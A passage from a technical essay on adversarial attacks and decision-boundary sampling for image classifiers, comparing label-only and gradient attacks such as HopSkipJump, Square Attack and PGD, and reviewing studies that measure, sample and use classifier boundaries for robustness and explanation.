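which is never shorter than searching the full space. The gain in accuracy and the loss from covering only part of the normal offset each other. A subspace helps only if it contains more of the normal than a random one would, which is why qFool uses smooth, low-frequency patterns.

### Distances at a stated number of queries

HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in its first round and $100\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, so 20,000 queries allow a little over 40 rounds. Even the last round uses only about 650 probes, which leaves the estimated normal about 70° from the true one on a CIFAR-10 image. The method still gets close because each round starts from the improved point found in the previous round.

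Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a 20-layer ResNet. When any wrong class counted as a success, the median $\ell_2$ distance from the original image was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. Boundary Attack, an older label-only search that proposes random steps and keeps only those that leave the image misclassified, reached 2.78, 2.34 and 0.27 at the same query counts.

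The cited white-box average for Carlini-Wagner with a chosen target class is 0.33. HopSkipJump's median for chosen classes was 0.41 after 5,000 queries and 0.21 after 20,000, so the two are roughly level at 5,000 to 10,000 queries, although this compares a median with a mean. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's label-only search was well behind, with a median for chosen classes of 10.95 after 20,000 queries, against a Carlini-Wagner average of 0.96.

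On networks with masked gradients, its performance hardly suffered. Chen and colleagues tested it on three defended MNIST networks:

- On a network with defensive distillation, it found errors within 0.3 in $\ell_\infty$ for 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000.
- On region-based classification, the figure was 82% after 2,000 queries.
- On an adversarially trained network, it succeeded on 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries, while BIM, a version of PGD, succeeded on 7.4%. The label-only search won here, which is one of the warning signs, but the best white-box attacks did about as well as it did.

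Search without gradients does worse when some of the classifier's answers are random. Bisection on an MNIST image takes about 15 halvings, so if each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 54% chance that at least one is. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the labels the classifier returned, HopSkipJump's median distance nearly quadrupled. Making each query three times and taking the majority answer brought the distance almost back to its original value, but took about three times as many queries.

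PopSkipJump estimates how noisy the labels are near the boundary and adjusts the number of probes to match. Its median distance was the same with 10% of labels wrong as with no wrong labels. In tests, several published defences based on randomness offered almost no extra protection against it.

### Better starting directions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argue that research on label-only search has concentrated on refining the search direction and neglected the starting point. Most methods start from random noise, an unrelated image or the same change to every pixel. A search limited to fewer than 100 queries has too few to recover from a bad start.

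Their alternative needs no queries. It splits the image into small blocks, measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies from block to block, and draws noise with the same pattern of variation. The sign of the noise at each pixel gives the starting direction. This is the correlated noise described in the earlier section, with the guess about which directions matter based on the image.

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary in $\ell_\infty$ was 0.069 along this direction and 0.341 along Gaussian noise. In $\ell_2$ the medians were 26.1 and 46.7, so the improvement shrinks from a factor of five to less than two. Both $\ell_2$ distances are far larger than those a gradient attack finds, so a good starting point only shortens the search that follows.

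The theory behind the direction is less convincing than the measurements. Liu and colleagues prove that the direction aligns with the gradient's signs on average if the network is sensitive to the frequencies in which the image varies. They report correlations between the two of 0.81 to 0.93 for a vision transformer. The direction also worked on ResNet-50, even though the correlation there was 0.03 in the brightness channel, to which networks are most sensitive.

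The attack then refines the direction by flipping the signs of groups of pixels, keeping together neighbouring pixels that start with the same sign. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and 50 queries, this changed the label of 55% of 200 ImageNet images, against 22.5% for the best earlier method, ADBA. Both reached 100% at 5,000 queries, so the better starting direction matters mainly when queries are scarce.

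HopSkipJump reached only 21% at 5,000 queries in this test, which is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' median of 0.017 on another ImageNet ResNet-50 at the same number of queries. The 2026 test probably used unfavourable settings for HopSkipJump, so ADBA is the fairer comparison.

### Why standard tests include a random search

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences that doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by ten. The third attack is FAB, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

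Square Attack changes the colours in a random square of the image by the full perturbation budget, and keeps the change if it shrinks the gap between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring other class. It repeats this with squares that get smaller as the search goes on. Square Attack needs the class scores, whereas HopSkipJump needs only the predicted label. Saturated probabilities, jagged losses and layers without derivatives affect Square Attack much less than PGD.

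AutoAttack includes Square Attack, a random search, because gradient attacks tend to fail together. On a network with masked gradients, another attack that follows the same gradients would find few extra errors, whereas a random search fails for different reasons. AutoAttack's code prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy noticeably below what the gradient attacks achieved, because that suggests the whole evaluation is unreliable.

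Liu and colleagues' 2026 measurements support the choice of squares. A single direction made from randomly coloured squares reached the boundary at a median $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.083, about four times closer than Gaussian noise. Their results were more modest on adversarially trained networks, where their best variant changed the label of 50.5% of ImageNet images and 22.5% of CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 queries, compared with 45% and 20% for ADBA. They ran no gradient attack on these networks, so the test can't show whether the gradients were masked.

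### Are the gradients at fault, or the attack?

Defenders of gradient attacks reply that most of these failures disappear after a small repair. In the saturated example, any of three changes is enough:

- Following the gap between the scores instead of the cross-entropy loss gives a slope of 20 and a gap of 20, so one DeepFool step lands exactly on the boundary.
- In 64-bit arithmetic the gradient is tiny but not zero, and PGD uses only its direction. This merely postpones the problem, which returns when the score gap reaches about 40.
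- With a budget of 1.5 and random starts, 46% of starts land where the 32-bit gradient is nonzero or the label has already changed. Five starts all fail less than 5% of the time.

Real networks show the same pattern. Carlini-Wagner, which follows score gaps, did about as well as HopSkipJump on the distilled network. An attack that takes its gradients at randomised inputs did as well as HopSkipJump on region-based classification. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that researchers broke many randomised defences by adapting white-box attacks to the noise. On the MNIST network in the table, 10,000 restarts cut accuracy under PGD from 65.8% to 6.4% at a budget of 3.0.

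That network is also the best evidence against the reply, because the figure was still 53.6% after 10,000 restarts at a budget of 2.0, when the true figure was at most 3.2%. But the method that exposed the error also relied on derivatives. FAB, another gradient attack, found much closer points than DeepFool on the masked MNIST network in the previous section. Both results suggest that the derivatives contained the information and the usual attacks used it badly.

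Changing the loss fixes most known cases, but only if someone has noticed the failure. A tester who runs only PGD may not notice it, and a search without gradients can reveal it. Some classifiers have no usable gradient to repair, such as the one Chen and colleagues built by rounding the pixels and passing them to a random forest, a vote among many decision trees. Gradients can also fade far from real data, which matters more for sampling the whole boundary than for attacking a photograph.

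Where gradients work, estimating the boundary's normal from labels alone takes many queries. By the cosine formula, getting within about 26° takes about 20,000 labels for a CIFAR-10 image and a million for an ImageNet image. One backward pass gives the same direction without the estimation error.

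## Nearest points and typical points as samples of the boundary

The comparisons so far started from one input and judged each method by how far away its boundary point was. Researchers also collect boundary points to learn about the boundary as a whole. For that purpose, the collection should be representative, and being close to an input doesn't make a point better. "Representative" and "typical" are defined only for a given region of input space and a given measure, which is the rule for how much each patch of boundary counts. Patches usually count in proportion to their area.

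### Four samples of one straight boundary

Let the boundary be the line segment $x_2 = 0$ from $x_1 = -10$ to $x_1 = 10$. The training points of class A lie one unit above it and those of class B one unit below, all spread evenly between $x_1 = -1$ and $x_1 = 1$. The table shows where four procedures find boundary points.

| Procedure | Within 0.5 of the centre | Within 1 of the centre |
|---|---|---|
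| Nearest boundary point to each training point | 50% | 100% |
| Bisection between random A–B pairs | 75% | 100% |
| Random direction from a random training point | 24% | 45% |
| Even spread along the boundary | 5% | 10% |

The nearest points all lie next to the data, on a tenth of the boundary. The crossings between pairs of training points are even more concentrated, because each is an average of two training positions and averages cluster in the middle. With photographs, these averages are blends of two images. More than half of the random directions cross the boundary beyond the data.

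The last row is less neutral than it looks, because its figures depend on where the boundary ends. If the line ran from $-100$ to $100$, the figures would be 0.5% and 1%, and nearly all of the sample would lie where there is no data.

### Known and unknown biases

In a real network, a gradient attack is also biased toward particular directions. It moves in the direction that changes the scores fastest, so if an image is 0.5 from the boundary with one class and 0.6 from the boundary with another, an untargeted attack will usually find only a point on the closer boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature and found that it tends to bend more at the points an attack finds than at points between two ordinary images.

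Keeping random draws with a small output gap has the opposite bias. If the search keeps every point with a gap below $\tau$, those points fill a layer of thickness $2\tau/\|\nabla g\|_2$ around the boundary. A patch where the scores change ten times more slowly therefore gets ten times as many points.

One can correct a bias whose size is known. A random direction from $x$ hits a small patch of boundary with a probability proportional to

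$$\frac{\cos\varphi}{t^{\,d-1}} \times \text{area},$$

where $t$ is the distance to the patch and $\varphi$ is the angle between the direction and the patch's normal. Weighting each crossing by $t^{d-1}/\cos\varphi$ would undo the bias in principle. For a CIFAR-10 image, though, a crossing 1% farther away would then count about $2 \times 10^{13}$ times as much, and a single point would decide the result. For PGD and DeepFool, nobody knows the probability of ending at a given patch, so even this correction isn't available.

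### The volume of a thin tube

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko avoid the problem by fixing the region in advance and drawing points evenly inside it. They then count how many of these points are within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. Those points fill a thin tube around it, and a formula that the mathematician Hermann Weyl published in 1939 relates the tube's volume to the boundary's:

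$$V(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon\Big(k_0 + \frac{\varepsilon^2 k_2}{3} + \dots\Big).$$

Here $k_0$ is the volume of the boundary (its area, in three dimensions) and $k_2$ depends on its curvature. For small $\varepsilon$ the curvature terms are negligible, so the share of points in the tube is approximately proportional to $k_0$.

To decide whether a point is in the tube, Burfitt and colleagues run FGSM with a budget of $\varepsilon$ and check whether the label changes. FGSM can miss a nearby boundary, so the count of points in the tube is a lower bound. The sampling error depends on the number of draws, not on the dimension. With the 100,000 draws they used, the chance that the estimated share is off by 0.01 or more is about 2 in a billion. But an error below 0.01 can still be large relative to a small share. If 0.1% of the draws land in the tube, the count is about 100, give or take 10.

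FGSM measures distance in $\ell_\infty$, while Weyl's formula needs $\ell_2$. The paper argues that the two differ only by a constant factor, and proves that for a randomly oriented flat boundary the $\ell_2$ distance averages about 0.80 times the $\ell_\infty$ distance. The printed figure can't be right, because the $\ell_2$ distance is never the smaller of the two. The theorem is missing a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, and the ratio should be about $0.8\sqrt{n}$, or 44 for CIFAR-10. The argument still holds for random orientations, because it needs only a nearly constant ratio, which they have. But trained boundaries aren't randomly oriented. Where a piece of boundary depends on only a few pixels, the ratio is close to 1 and the $\ell_\infty$ tube is much thinner, so that piece gets less weight than its area warrants.

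### Three regions and their results

Burfitt and colleagues define three regions. The first is the whole cube of possible inputs. The second is the set of small cubes around the training images, in which each pixel can differ from the image by up to 0.2 (0.05 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10). The third is the set of small cubes around 10,000 boundary points, each found by bisecting ten times between two training images of different classes.

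The second region is only loosely "near the training data". A point drawn uniformly from a cube of half-width 0.2 around an MNIST image is typically 3.2 from the image in $\ell_2$ distance, so the measurement describes the boundary among noisy images, not the close points that attacks find.

They trained ten networks for each of several rates of dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of neurons at each training step to prevent overfitting. The results for convolutional networks were:

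| Data and training algorithm | Dropout with the best test accuracy | Dropout with the smallest volume near training data | Volume between classes as dropout rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 0.5 | 0.5 | rises |
| MNIST, Adam | 0.4 | 0.3 | rises |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam | 0.3–0.4 | 0.3 | rises slightly |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | levels off from 0.3 | 0.2–0.3 | rises slightly, with much noise |

The paper's general claim that better networks have smaller boundaries holds near the training images, but between the classes, the better MNIST networks had larger boundaries than those trained without dropout.

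For fully connected networks, the pattern varied by dataset. On MNIST, the volume near the training data was smallest around the best dropout rate. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell steadily, and accuracy was best where the volume between classes peaked. On CIFAR-10, three small peaks in accuracy matched three dips in the volume between classes. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best networks occur at a peak or dip in one of the two measures. The evidence for this is weak, because a peak or dip in either of two noisy curves would have counted as support.

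They left out the results for the whole cube because the measurements were too noisy to be informative.

### Gradients far from the data

Burfitt and colleagues also report that, in networks trained well past their best test loss, points that weren't close to the boundary increasingly had vanishingly small gradients. The computer often returned exactly zero, which leaves FGSM with no direction to move in. FGSM became significantly less effective except near the training data, and they recommend a different attack for measurements farther away.

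They attribute the zero gradients to the network's output having almost converged, which is the saturation described in the previous section. This should have little effect on the tube count. A point inside the tube is at most 0.003 from the boundary in $\ell_\infty$, so for its probability to round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the score gap would have to grow extremely steeply, to about 17 over that distance. Most of the points with zero gradients are therefore probably outside the tube, where FGSM's failure counts them correctly.

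The problem is worse for a boundary search that starts at a random input. Random sampling reaches regions with no data but rarely lands near a boundary there, and a gradient attack started from one of these samples may have no useful gradient to follow to the boundary.

### Attacking first, then bisecting

Several methods combine the two approaches by using an attack to find one end of a segment, then bisecting the segment to find a boundary point. DeepDIG uses autoencoders for the attack. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024) use PGD in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*. They want to estimate how far to trust explanations that score each input feature's importance, because they argue that these scores become unreliable where the boundary is complicated.

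To sample the boundary of one class, say "cat", on a ten-class image network, they:

1. Draw 500 training images that the network labels "cat" and 50 from each of the other nine classes.
2. Run PGD on each image, pushing cats towards any other label and the rest towards "cat".
3. Try 14 budgets from 0 to 1 and keep the successful result with the smallest budget.
4. Bisect between each image and its own attacked version.

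This gives up to 950 boundary points per class. Covering all the classes in both directions makes the sample more varied than attacking a single class would, but every point is still close to a training image, in a direction found with PGD.

The procedure also discards any image for which no budget works. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 allows PGD to turn any image into any other, so a failure at that budget means the search missed a boundary that was within reach. The discarded images are therefore likely to be those with misleading gradients, which leaves a gap in the sample where gradient attacks are least reliable. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the boundary involves a trade-off between computing time and accuracy or sample bias.

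They then weight each boundary point by $e^{-0.1 t^2}$, where $t$ is its distance from the input they are explaining. A point at distance 5 counts about 9% as much as a point at distance 1. This explicit choice of measure is sensible for a question about the surroundings of one input.

### Planes through real images

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) sample the boundary without any attack. They classify 2,500 points on the plane through three training images, covering the images and a small margin around them. The boundary appears as the curves where the label changes. To compare networks, they repeat this for 500 triplets, which takes 1.25 million runs of each classifier.

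They chose these planes because random ones contained little of the decision boundary. When they built planes from images of random pixels, DenseNet labelled every point "bird", so there was no boundary to find. A vision transformer labelled the points "frog" or "automobile". Images made by shuffling the pixels of photographs also fell into a few classes.

They support this with a lemma. Let $f$ be a network output between 0 and 1 that changes by at most $L/\sqrt{n}$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. For an image of uniform random pixels, $f$ is then within $t$ of its median with probability at least

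$$1 - \frac{L\,e^{-\pi n t^2/L^2}}{\pi t\sqrt{n}}.$$

The main text has $2\pi$ in the exponent, but the proof supports only $\pi$. With $n = 3072$ and $L = 10$, more than 99% of random images are within 0.2 of the median. Real networks are much steeper than that near photographs. SuperDeepFool needed an average change of 0.11 on CIFAR-10. If a probability falls from nearly 1 to one half over that distance, $L$ is at least 250 and the formula guarantees nothing. The lemma needs one value of $L$ for the whole cube, so the pictures are better evidence than the proof.

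Networks disagree more often at points on planes through images than on the images themselves. Two ResNet-18 networks trained from different random starting weights gave the same label to 96% of CIFAR-10 test images, but to only 84% of the points on the planes. For vision transformers, the figures were 87% and 75%. Somepalli and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths with 20% of the training labels wrong. At the width where test error peaked, the decision regions broke up into many small fragments, whereas much narrower and much wider networks had smooth regions.

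These planes contain only blends of three images and almost never include the directions in which the boundary is closest. An image can be in the middle of a wide, uniform region on the plane while the boundary is 0.1 away in a direction the plane doesn't include. The warped slices in the *Adversarial Spheres* experiment appeared only when the plane included an attack direction.

### Measuring robustness

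Measuring robustness to a deliberate attack requires the nearest boundary point. Typical points give distances that are too large and can rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose one CIFAR-10 network has a flat boundary 0.1 from an image, and another has a boundary 0.2 away that curves around the image with a radius of 20. By the earlier calculations, the median random direction crosses the boundary at 8.2 for the first network and at about 2.6 for the second. Random directions therefore make the first network look about three times as robust, although its nearest boundary point is half as far away.

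In the supplement to their paper, Somepalli and colleagues measure margins this way, averaging the distance to the boundary along five random directions for each of 1,000 training points. Wrong labels in the training set shrank the margins, and mislabelled points had much smaller margins than correctly labelled ones. These comparisons describe typical distances to the boundary, but they don't show which network would be harder to attack. For random noise, such as that from a poor camera, the typical distance is the right measure, and the distance to the nearest boundary point underestimates robustness.

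### Describing the boundary's shape

Describing the boundary's shape requires points spread over a stated region by a stated rule. Nearest points make the boundary look more curved than it is, and they cover only the part near the data. The tube method comes closest to a proper sample because it spreads its points evenly before the test.

Boundary points between random pairs of images are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* scores a boundary's complexity from the points that bisection finds between images of two classes. The score measures how evenly these points spread, from 0 if they lie on a line to 1 if they spread equally in all directions. Three cat-and-dog networks with test accuracies of 73%, 63% and 58% scored 0.850, 0.877 and 0.887, so the more accurate networks had simpler boundaries by this measure.

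But the spread of the points also reflects the spread of the images. A flat boundary in 30 dimensions, sampled with evenly spread data, would score 0.99. The paper acknowledges that a score means nothing on its own and that scores are comparable only between networks trained on the same data. It also notes that a low score doesn't prove the boundary is simple, because a few points on a lumpy surface can happen to line up.

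### Explaining one decision

An explanation of a single decision should use the nearest boundary point, since it shows the smallest change that would have altered the answer. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, illustrate this with a model that recommends against bail for an unemployed 40-year-old man with two prior arrests. The recommendation would change if he were 54, if he had no prior arrests, or if he were 45 with one prior arrest. They give the last of these as the smallest change.

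The smallest change depends on how years are weighed against arrests. With an $\ell_2$ distance, the combined change is the smallest of the three only if one arrest counts as much as roughly 3 to 13 years of age. Removing both arrests is the smallest change below that range, and adding 14 years is the smallest above it. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary leave the scaling to the user. They also let the user fix some features and search over the others. If only one continuous feature is left, the search reduces to bisection or a similar method.

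A typical boundary point would explain a decision poorly, because moving in a random direction changes every feature at once and by more than necessary. LIME, an explanation method, perturbs the input at random until it has points on both sides of the boundary, then fits a straight boundary between them. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary object that on a deep network the fitted boundary can contradict the network's decision.

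When the input is a photograph, the nearest boundary point usually looks identical to the original, so it shows that the label is fragile but gives a person no information about why the network chose it. A blend of two photographs is visibly different from the original, but the change isn't small and the blend doesn't depict anything real. A useful explanation of an image's label needs a further condition that keeps the boundary point recognisable as a different object, and neither a plain gradient attack nor random sampling includes one.
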